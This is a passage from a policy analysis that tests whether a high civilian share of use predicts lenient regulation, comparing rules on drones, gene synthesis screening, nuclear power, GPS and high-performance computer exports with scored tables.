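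A federal appeals court has also questioned the government's public case against DJI. In August 2026 it considered a separate Pentagon list, which bars the military from contracting with the company. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, quote the court's finding that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The judges didn't clear DJI but sent the case back to the lower court, partly because that court had relied only on unclassified evidence.

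Protectionism is only part of the explanation. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, DJI's main American rival, for selling drones to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. A government that expects to need drones in a war has reason to worry about depending on Chinese suppliers, even if domestic manufacturers profit from the remedy. TechRadar also reports that Skydio would not fully endorse the military-grade proposal, which weakens the claim that the industry simply wrote it.

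Security and trade goals are hard to separate here because a larger American drone industry serves both. Testing the claim about civilian use may not require separating them, because if a high civilian share protected a technology, it should have protected drones from both kinds of restriction. But the restrictions are not evidence of how governments respond to misuse. They stop a farmer from replacing her spraying drone because of concerns about industry and foreign dependence.

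### Range, payload and speed

The Missile Technology Control Regime is voluntary, but its members should refuse nearly all requests to export drones in its strictest category, those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A photographer's quadcopter carries perhaps a kilogram, so it falls outside that category. The less strict category does include one kind of farm machine, an autonomous drone with a spray system of more than 20 litres, which could also spread a chemical or biological weapon.

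The United States has repeatedly changed how it applies the regime's strictest category without changing the regime's text. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, explained the first revision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the revision moved selected drones that can't exceed 800 kilometres an hour into the less strict category, where officials consider each sale on its merits. For example, the Reaper, an American attack drone, carries far more than 500 kilograms and flies much further than 300 kilometres. It no longer faced a presumption of refusal because its top speed is under 500 kilometres an hour.

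President Biden kept this policy. In January 2025 he also loosened export controls for partners with strong export rules (Arms Control Association, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*, 2025). In September 2025 the Trump administration decided to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* wanted the United States to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

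Foreign availability explains these changes well. The Washington Institute (2025) argues that China, Turkey and others had filled the gap left by American restraint. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* considers even the 2025 revision too cautious, now that missiles and drones are widely available. Civilian use cannot explain the changes, because attack drones have no civilian buyers. The United States relaxed its export rules for attack drones in the same year it stopped approving new foreign drones for American hobbyists.

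### Countries that ban private drones

A 2017 Egyptian law requires the defence ministry's permission to import, make, sell, own or use a drone, and offenders can go to prison. Morocco has required permission to import one since 2015, and customs officers often confiscate tourists' drones. Anyone in Germany can buy the same quadcopters. Since the product and its possible civilian uses are the same, the differences in regulation must come from the states. Egypt, for example, was fighting an insurgency in Sinai, and its army has long been sensitive about photographs of its bases.

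Egypt has few civilian drone users to protect, and a defender of the claim could cite this to explain the ban. But the ban is an obvious reason there are so few, much as strict rules once held back civilian encryption.

The case of the United Arab Emirates avoids this problem because the government banned flying after a hobby had already developed. On 17 January 2022, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and long-range drones, killing three people. Five days later, the interior ministry grounded recreational drones nationwide, saying that some flyers had entered prohibited areas. Hobbyists' quadcopters couldn't have flown from Yemen, and the share of them in civilian use can hardly have changed in five days. The government began lifting the ban in stages in November 2024.

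India, by contrast, made it easier to fly drones after an attack. It had barred civilians from flying them in 2014 and begun to allow it under detailed rules in 2018. In June 2021 two drones dropped explosives on an air force base in Jammu. Two months later the government relaxed its rules, cutting the number of forms from 25 to 5, because it wanted a domestic drone industry. In February 2022 it banned imports of finished drones, except for research, defence and security, but still let companies import parts.

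### Flight, sale and export

The leniency scale gives quite different results for flying a drone, buying one and sending one abroad. "Not covered" means the regime in that row doesn't regulate the activity.

| Regime | Main aim | Flight | Sale or import | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US small-drone rules | Air safety and crime | 2 for most recreation, 3 for business | Not covered | Not covered |
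| US Covered List | Spying and foreign dependence | 0 | 4 for most new foreign models, 0 for approved ones | Not covered |
| US policy on large military drones | Military supply | Not covered | Not covered | 4 before 2020, now 3 for many |
| EU flight categories | Air safety | 2 for most open flights, 3 for riskier ones | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's export controls | Military supply | Not covered | Not covered | 3 for listed items, 4 for military use |
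| Egypt, since 2017 | State security | 3 | 3 | Not covered |
| United Arab Emirates, 2022–24 | State security | 4 for recreation | Not covered | Not covered |
| India, since 2022 | Air safety and domestic industry | 2 or 3 | 4 for most finished imports | Not covered |

Egypt's law scores 3, which is no stricter than the American rule for businesses, although Egypt requires the army's consent and the United States requires a multiple-choice test. The American score for business flights was also 3 before Part 107, when each company had to ask for its own exemption, so the scale misses most of the relaxation that Part 107 brought.

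Apart from the rules on foreign suppliers and military exports, the American and European responses to misuse look rather mild. After Mosul and Gatwick, people could still buy a drone without a background check, and most of the new restrictions concerned where they flew it or what the police could do about it. This fits the weak form of the claim, but the limited harm a small drone can do could also explain it. A small drone can kill several people or close an airport, whereas the gravest misuse of a chemical precursor could kill thousands. Governments may have been lenient with drone buyers because there were so many of them, or because no attack in their own countries had yet been bad enough to prompt stricter rules.

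## Gene synthesis: from voluntary screening to binding rules

A scientist can order a piece of DNA by pasting its sequence into a company's website and receive it by post. Gene synthesis companies sell short strands called oligonucleotides, longer double-stranded pieces and whole genes. They measure length in nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

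*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that drug companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms make most gene synthesis purchases. The civilian share is therefore probably close to 100%, whether measured by users, volume or revenue. If a high civilian share were enough to keep rules lenient, gene synthesis would be among the least regulated technologies.

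Regulators worry that someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus instead of having to obtain a sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with a 2002 report by scientists in New York State that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company name and had a short, deliberately harmless piece of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London.

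No publicly known attack has used DNA from a synthesis company. Someone may have tried and failed unnoticed, but regulators have no record of misuse from which to estimate what share of use is harmful.

### How companies screen orders

A company that screens its orders verifies the customer's identity and checks the name against a sanctions list. Software compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known genes to see whether it closely matches part of a regulated pathogen or toxin. If it does, an expert reviews the match and may ask what the DNA is for and where the customer works. The company then fills the order, refuses it or contacts the FBI.

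Suppose a university vaccine group orders a synthetic copy of a gene from a regulated virus. The company's screening software flags the order, a reviewer confirms that the group studies that virus, and the DNA ships a little late. A laboratory that orders yeast genes may never notice the check. Screening therefore spares most lawful customers much of the burden of needing a licence for every purchase.

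No reliable figure exists for the share of orders that companies flag. In 2024 interviews with 18 companies, summarised by Epstein and colleagues, Kane and Parker found that the sensitivity of screening varied between companies, so one company's flag rate would be a poor guide to the industry's. Tests since 2024 have found gaps in some companies' screening, though the industry called one of these tests misleading.

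Expert review is expensive, and the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the price of an expert's time. A hypothetical $50 review takes 5% of the revenue from a $1,000 order but half the revenue from a $100 order. A company that skips the review can therefore charge less than its competitors.

### Sixteen years of guidance

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a list of worrying sequences, which started what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war" with firms that used human reviewers. Critics considered the automated check weaker than the screening many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew it within months. They then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promised to have experts review suspicious matches.

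In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended mandatory standards and proposed tying research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and wouldn't need to build a new regulatory system. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published that guidance in 2010, but left out oligonucleotides, partly because they are harder to turn into a pathogen and partly because screening would have been much more difficult for their makers.

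| | Shortest stretch to check | Main suppliers covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 nucleotides | Makers of double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | 50 nucleotides | Makers and resellers of DNA and RNA, makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Funding condition, suppliers vouch for themselves |
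| 2026 policy | 50 nucleotides | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Funding condition, government verifies the screening |

HHS (2023) called its revised guidance "recommended baseline standards" and widened it to cover sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity even if they come from unregulated organisms. It also asked customers to keep records when they passed on sequences of concern.

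That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that made the advice a condition of federal funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed its practices. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers they could choose their own screening software, as long as it met any existing federal standards.

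The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and strengthen enforcement. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the order for creating uncertainty while benchtop machines were becoming easier to get, and Epstein and colleagues heard from academics who disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied. The United States had returned to voluntary screening although the president said he wanted stricter rules, and its DNA customers played no part in the change.

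### What the 2026 policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It applies to organisations that receive federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. These organisations will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers" on a public list that HHS maintains with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

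To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screeners and suppliers catch what they should. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this as an improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy also goes further than the 2024 framework on benchtop machines. Under it, they must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

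An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. It may also face a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

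Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A federally funded university and a privately funded start-up could order the same gene for the same lawful, civilian vaccine research, but only the university would have to use a listed supplier, because the requirement depends on who funds the work.

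### Bills to cover everybody else

Two bipartisan bills would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, and the Commerce Department to list the sequences of concern. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers' screening, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

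The House bill, H.R. 10197, also concerns gene synthesis security. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), the bill's sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It argues that a statute would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later administration could revise without Congress.

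The bills have unusual supporters. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a 3 June appeal for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and of the equipment that makes the DNA. FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter. Its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

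The signatories credit online ordering with speeding up vaccine development and giving small teams abilities that only major institutions used to have, and they don't suggest that lawful use is shrinking. An AI company gives up very little by supporting rules for DNA makers, and such rules might reduce the pressure to restrict AI models. The DNA makers' signatures are better evidence of industry support because those companies would have to follow the rules.

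### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain's guidance of October 2024 resembles the American guidance of 2023. It covers suppliers, customers and benchtop machines, and advises suppliers to have customers update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Britain has no rule similar to the American funding condition.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further than NSTM-6 by covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever its customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

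New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have large markets but no national screening policy, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its standards.

Mehta and Hopkins attribute the pattern to market size and to informal contacts between officials, and the contacts would explain New Zealand's early interest despite its small market. They also observe that the EU and New Zealand have tended to regulate technology more strictly than Britain. None of these explanations involves a difference in who uses synthetic DNA, and British laboratories are unlikely to use it much less lawfully than French ones.

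### Why did the rules tighten?

In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, even though hardly anybody could have done it. In 2018 Canadian researchers published a way to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues report that the federal government and the industry then began to consider stronger screening. Fear of a catastrophe explains why officials kept returning to the subject, but not why they waited until the 2020s to make screening compulsory.

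Fear of AI fits that timing better. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Many of these were reports, letters or bills that never passed, so the count measures attention better than strictness. The first funding condition is better evidence, because it came from an executive order about AI. The order's drafters worried that AI could help people misuse synthetic DNA, for example by giving instructions to someone without the necessary training.

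The lower screening threshold, though, came mainly from changes in DNA technology and advice from people who used the old guidance. HHS began to reconsider that guidance in 2018, asked for public comments in August 2020, and lowered the threshold to 50 nucleotides in its draft of April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI seems to have mattered more in turning the guidance into an obligation.

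Supporters of screening also describe synthesis as a chokepoint, since a digital sequence is harmless until somebody makes the molecule. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls it an "outstanding" one. Synthesis is a necessary step for people who start from a sequence, but it is not limited to a few suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify.

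With so many suppliers, foreign availability would normally favour lenient rules. The American government got around this by using its position as a funder. It doesn't need to inspect a foreign supplier if no American university can buy from that supplier until it qualifies. American buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

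### Companies that asked for regulation

DNA makers have mostly supported regulation, contrary to the usual account of lobbying, in which the few firms that would pay for a rule fight it. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium partly to lobby for clear regulation before anything went wrong, and American firms such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports, from interviews with companies and scientists, that many in the industry favour mandatory screening and already screen.

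That last fact explains much of their enthusiasm, because a firm that already pays for expert reviewers would gain from a rule that made its cheaper rivals pay too. The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with ones that skip safeguards. Companies also have reason to worry about each other's safeguards, because a disaster involving one supplier's DNA could turn customers and regulators against all of them.

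Industry support has limits. When Maryland considered its own licensing scheme in 2021, a state technology association opposed it, arguing for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The sponsors withdrew the bill. Industry support also can't explain the timing of federal action by itself, because companies had wanted clear regulation for well over a decade before the government made screening a funding condition. Their support probably made the rules easier to adopt once officials were worried enough to want them.

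Large companies could use the rules to drive out small ones. AEI replies that several screening tools, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, are free, so a start-up doesn't have to write its own software. Free software helps, but somebody still has to investigate the matches and keep the records. Mehta and Hopkins hope that independent screening firms will do this work for small suppliers at a reasonable price.

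### Will screening do any good?

Some biologists consider screening requirements largely performative because universities already supervise dangerous research, though that supervision does little about buyers outside universities. Others have long argued that making a virus takes practical skills that nobody can learn from a written protocol. Epstein and colleagues answer that more people are acquiring these skills and that AI models may reduce the expertise needed.

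Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has become more favourable to binding rules. In 2010 she welcomed the voluntary guidance and advised against anything stricter, but in 2021 she testified for the Maryland bill. She still doubts that screening is enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes her concern that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. NSTM-6 also covers only new benchtop machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

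Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder, but he criticised its vague wording and the 50-nucleotide threshold, below which orders are not screened. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. If NIST verified too few screeners, universities might struggle to find listed suppliers, and the burden on lawful research would grow.

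AI tools could also design harmful sequences that don't resemble anything on a list. Mehta and Hopkins recommend standards that test whether a screener can recognise what a sequence does, and they report that NIST has made encouraging progress. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

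### Scores before and after 2026

The scores below are for domestic sales of ordinary synthetic DNA. They exclude the smallpox genome and the few others that are themselves strictly controlled. Exports of certain pathogen genes already needed a licence, which scores 3.

| Regime | Publicly funded buyers | Private buyers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| United States, 2010 to 2024 | 1 | 1 |
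| United States, 2024 framework as planned | 3 | 1 |
| United States, May 2025 to November 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| United States, NSTM-6 in full force | 3 | 1 |
| United States, if S. 3741 passes | 3 | 3 |
| Britain, since October 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union, proposed Biotech Act | 3 | 3 |
| New Zealand, proposed bill | 3 | 3 |

American researchers with federal grants won't feel the full effect until the purchasing deadlines arrive, but the government has already committed to moving them from 1 to 3. Their use of DNA was overwhelmingly lawful under the voluntary guidance and still is. This is good evidence against the strong form of the claim. It also counts against the weak form as an explanation of why rules change, since officials tightened them without any sign that the civilian share of use had fallen.

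A defender of the weak form can fairly answer that other things were not equal. AI raised officials' estimates of the harm from misuse, and free software lowered the cost of checking lawful orders. In the illustrative model, both changes make a rule more worthwhile even if the harmful share stays the same. The high lawful share may still have influenced the kind of rule governments chose, because screening lets nearly everyone keep buying DNA, whereas a quantity cap would have stopped much of the research that makes the technology valuable.

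## The five cases scored side by side

Gene synthesis rules tightened while nearly all customers were lawful, and encryption export rules loosened as lawful customers multiplied. Each case alone supports a different conclusion about civilian use. Putting all five technologies in one table makes it harder to pick only the case that suits an argument.

The table shows peacetime rules in late 2026, except that the gene synthesis scores assume the new American policy is in full force. On the leniency scale, 0 means no specific rule and 4 means a cap or ban for most holders.

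| | Chemical precursors | Encryption | Satellite imagery | Drones | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian share of users | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Civilian share of volume | Nearly all | Probably nearly all | Unclear | Perhaps under half | Nearly all |
| Civilian share of revenue | Nearly all | Probably most | Perhaps under half | Unknown | Nearly all |
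| Worst-case harm | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Foreign availability | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Chokepoint | Weak for most | Weak for software, strong for online services | Strong | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of telling uses apart | Low | Low | Low | Low for small drones | Medium, with screening |
| Domestic use | 0 to 4 | 0 in most democracies | 3 for operators, 0 for viewers | 2 or 3 in the US and EU | Not scored |
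| Domestic sale | 0 to 4, often 2 | 0, but 4 for Apple's feature in Britain | 0 for most American images, 3 for sensitive German ones | US: 0 for approved models, 4 for most new foreign ones | US: 3 for publicly funded buyers, 1 for others |
| Export | 0 to 4, often 3 | 0 for mass-market products, otherwise up to 3 | Same as sale | 3 for China's listed items | 3 for certain pathogen genes, otherwise 0 |

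### Setting the scores

The share of users is the most reliable of the three measures of civilian use, and the volume figure for drones is the least reliable. The true civilian share of drones could easily be above half, though the available counts give 16%. Those counts are the 837,513 registrations in the United States and the 4.5 million attack drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. They leave out every civilian drone in Europe and China, and they compare one year's purchases with a register that took a decade to build.

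Worst-case harm is high if one plausible misuse could directly kill thousands of people, and low if it would probably kill a few. It is medium if the technology itself kills nobody but could help an attacker kill many. Encryption and imagery are both rated medium, though a police chief might well rate encryption higher. The high rating for gene synthesis is also debatable, because it is based on a kind of attack that nobody is known to have carried out.

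The foreign availability grade depends on whether a refused buyer could find a good substitute abroad. Chemicals get a medium because many of the governments whose companies make precursors coordinate their export licences. The chokepoint grade depends on how few firms a regulator would need to supervise. Gene synthesis gets a compromise grade because hundreds of companies make DNA, but a single funder, the American government, can steer a large share of their customers.

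Most of the technologies score low on distinguishability because the same product serves both kinds of user. Gene synthesis scores a little higher because software can compare an order with known pathogens, but its score would fall if AI tools could design dangerous sequences that don't match any of them.

Encryption's score of 0 for domestic use leaves out some strict rules. Britain and Australia can compel companies to help investigators, a power scored separately at 3. Counting that power as a limit on domestic use would move encryption from the lenient end of the table to the strict end.

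As with Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, whoever sets these grades already knows the outcomes.

### The strong form fails five times

Each technology has at least one counterexample to the strong form of the claim that dominant civilian use predicts lenient regulation. The United States limits retail sales of a cold medicine. Britain has ordered Apple to maintain access to data that a feature would otherwise prevent the company from reading. Every country in the imagery comparison licenses satellite operators. The United States also refuses to approve most new foreign drones and will require federally funded laboratories to buy DNA from listed suppliers.

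A defender could reply that strict rules usually apply to a dangerous part of a technology, which may have a lower civilian share than the whole. This is true of nerve agents, which have almost no civilian use, but not of cold medicine or made-to-order DNA, because nearly all buyers of the strictly regulated part are lawful too.

### The weak form depends on the measure

The civilian share of users is about the same for all five technologies, but their scores for domestic sale range from 0 to 4, so this share can't explain the differences in score. A comparison by users therefore neither supports the weak form nor counts against it, because the weak form makes no prediction when the shares are equal.

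Revenue is more useful for comparing the cases. DigitalGlobe earned most of its 2015 revenue from the American government. If it was typical of imagery companies, the weak form predicts the strictest rules of the five for imagery and some of the most lenient for chemicals and synthetic DNA. The rules for American peacetime sales are roughly the opposite. Anyone can buy most satellite images without a check, while many chemical and DNA sales require one.

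The revenue measure fits the wartime evidence better, since Planet withheld its images at the request of its largest customer. It also fits the fact that satellite operators need licences. But one company's accounts from 2015 are weak evidence for scoring a whole industry, and someone defending the hypothesis can't fairly measure dominant use by revenue in wartime and by number of users in peacetime.

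### Counting early and late periods separately

Splitting each case into an early and a late period, as Vaynman and Volpe did with some of theirs, turns five cases into ten observations, or five changes:

| Rule | Earlier score | Later score | Civilian use in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American encryption exports | 3 in 1994 for general-purpose products with keys over 40 bits | 2 for most private buyers at the end of 2000 | Grew |
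| American sales of the sharpest satellite images | 4 before 2014 | 0 for most images since 2020 | Grew |
| American hobby drones | 1 before December 2015 | 2 for most now | Grew |
| Sulphuric acid in the EU | 2 under the 2013 regulation | 4 for the public since 2021 | No known fall |
| Synthetic DNA for federally funded American buyers | 1 from 2010 | 3 under the 2026 policy | No known fall |

The rules on encryption and imagery changed as the weak form predicts, and those on hobby drones changed in the opposite direction. Something other than a falling civilian share must have made the rules on sulphuric acid and synthetic DNA stricter.

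The apparent two successes out of five depend on the choice of rules and dates. Using the drone rules for businesses instead of hobbyists would add a success, because the United States made commercial flights much easier in 2016, even though the old and new rules both score 3. Ending the imagery row in April 2026 would remove a success. Splitting each case in two doesn't double the evidence, because the two halves share a government, an industry and much of their history.

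### Why five cases cannot rank the causes

The table has five possible explanations for the leniency scores: civilian share, worst-case harm, foreign availability, chokepoints and distinguishability. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. A statistical model with a weight for each explanation and a starting level of strictness would have six unknowns and only five observations, so many different sets of weights would fit the scores equally well. Including lobbying, court rulings or trade rivalry would add more unknowns.

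Foreign availability is nearly as uniform as civilian share. Four of the five technologies are now easy to get abroad, so we can learn very little about whether availability matters by comparing them today. Its effect is visible only over time, as when foreign companies began to sell sharper satellite images.

The choice of cases adds a bias, because these five technologies attracted attention through disputes over how to regulate them. Tents and tinned food are also dual-use in the older sense, since armies need both, but their regulation attracts little debate. The sample leaves out hundreds of such mostly civilian products, which have few special rules and would support the weak form. It also leaves out any technology that governments restricted so early that no civilian market developed.

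The biggest gap in the sample is technologies with a low civilian share. Only parts of the five cases fit this description, such as the nerve agents on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention and large attack drones. Both have had strict rules, as the weak form predicts. But both are also unusually lethal, so worst-case harm predicts strict rules too.

Civilian nuclear power, GPS and high-performance computers offer a partial check, because they are not a random sample either and all three have mainly civilian uses. But they widen the range of outcomes, since states kept strict rules on nuclear power and loosened the rules on the other two.

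### Nuclear power

The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* counts 442 reactors, which supply about 9% of the world's electricity. Homes and businesses use nearly all of that power, so the civilian share is very high. Vaynman and Volpe still rate nuclear technology low on civilian integration because it has few uses besides generating electricity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and no other civilian industry in this comparison faces comparable monitoring. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

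Worst-case harm is the obvious explanation. According to James Acton's chapter in the volume Harris edited, the IAEA thinks somebody might be able to make a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from eight kilograms of plutonium. Some experts think even less would be enough. Diverting a small amount of fuel could therefore matter enormously, even if the rest is used to generate electricity.

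Chokepoints also help states regulate nuclear technology. Acton counted only fifteen countries that enriched uranium or separated plutonium from spent fuel, and governments are closely involved in the industry nearly everywhere.

Safeguards also differ between countries with similar reactors. The IAEA reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had voluntary agreements, under which the agency checked material in selected facilities. A power station in Japan is therefore under stricter international supervision than a similar one in the United States, though both generate electricity for civilians. This difference makes sense if the rules depend on added harm, because a few more kilograms of plutonium would change little for a country that already has thousands of warheads, but it makes equal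 sense if the nuclear-weapon states wrote lenient terms for themselves.

### GPS

The American military built the Global Positioning System and for years deliberately made its public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while the encrypted military signal was accurate to 20 metres or better. President Clinton ended the practice at midnight on 1 May 2000.

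Civilians had dominated GPS well before then. *GPS* (Rhea, 1997), an article in a military electronics magazine, cites an industry estimate of 537,000 users in 1995, of whom only 52,000 were military. That makes the civilian share 90%, or about 94% by the article's sales figures for that year. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) puts the civilian market at only three times the military one, or 75% of the total. By any of these figures, GPS use was mostly civilian, yet the government went on degrading the signal for another five years.

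The weak form fits GPS better, since the signal improved as the civilian market grew. By May 2000, GPS had more than four million users and an $8 billion market, according to the White House press release announcing the end of signal degradation, *President Clinton* (2000). Clinton gave civilian safety, science and commerce as reasons in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000).

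Clinton also gave two military reasons for ending Selective Availability. Threat assessments had found that ending it would have "minimal impact on national security", and the armed forces had shown that they could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without affecting civilian users in the rest of the world. He had promised in 1996 to end the practice by 2006, and the new regional method probably helps explain why he did it six years early.

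The old restriction had also become easier to get around. A ground station that knows its own position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. Pace and colleagues reported that this brought civilian accuracy to 5 to 10 metres or less. By 2000, 34 countries had networks of such beacons, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. Pace and colleagues had also warned that if the United States became an unreliable steward of GPS, it would encourage foreign alternatives. So civilian growth, workarounds, possible competitors and a more precise military tool all favoured ending the restriction.

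The government made the change permanent in 2007, when it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

### High-performance computers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which can forecast the weather or help to design nuclear weapons. It measured them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the limits rose:

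| Date | Export allowed without an individual licence up to |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996, for countries such as China and Russia | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians |
| February 2000, same countries | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilians |
| 2001, same countries | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002, same countries | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It had to rise quickly to avoid restricting ordinary office equipment. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

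Most buyers seem to have been civilians throughout. *Computer Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the government approved 4,092 of these computers for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Only 141 (3.4%) needed a licence, a sign that the buyer might have military connections.

Even so, a few diversions led Congress to tighten the rules in 1997, despite thousands of apparently innocent purchases. The 1996 policy had left exporters to work out whether a customer was military. Sixteen IBM machines then turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons site, and a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military institute. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* explains that Congress responded by making exporters notify the Commerce Department before such sales.

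Foreign availability doesn't explain the 1996 relaxation well. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that sensitive countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American firms reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

Buyers' ability to link ordinary machines together better explains the later increases. A subsequent GAO report, also called *Export Controls*, described clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and judged the control on individual machines ineffective. By then, buyers could replace a restricted American computer with a cluster of unrestricted ones, many of them also American. Civilian demand mattered because it made fast computers cheap and common. This is Rosner's point about rare capabilities becoming ordinary, and it would hold even if officials had no sympathy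 for civilian buyers.

### Worst-case harm fits best, except on timing

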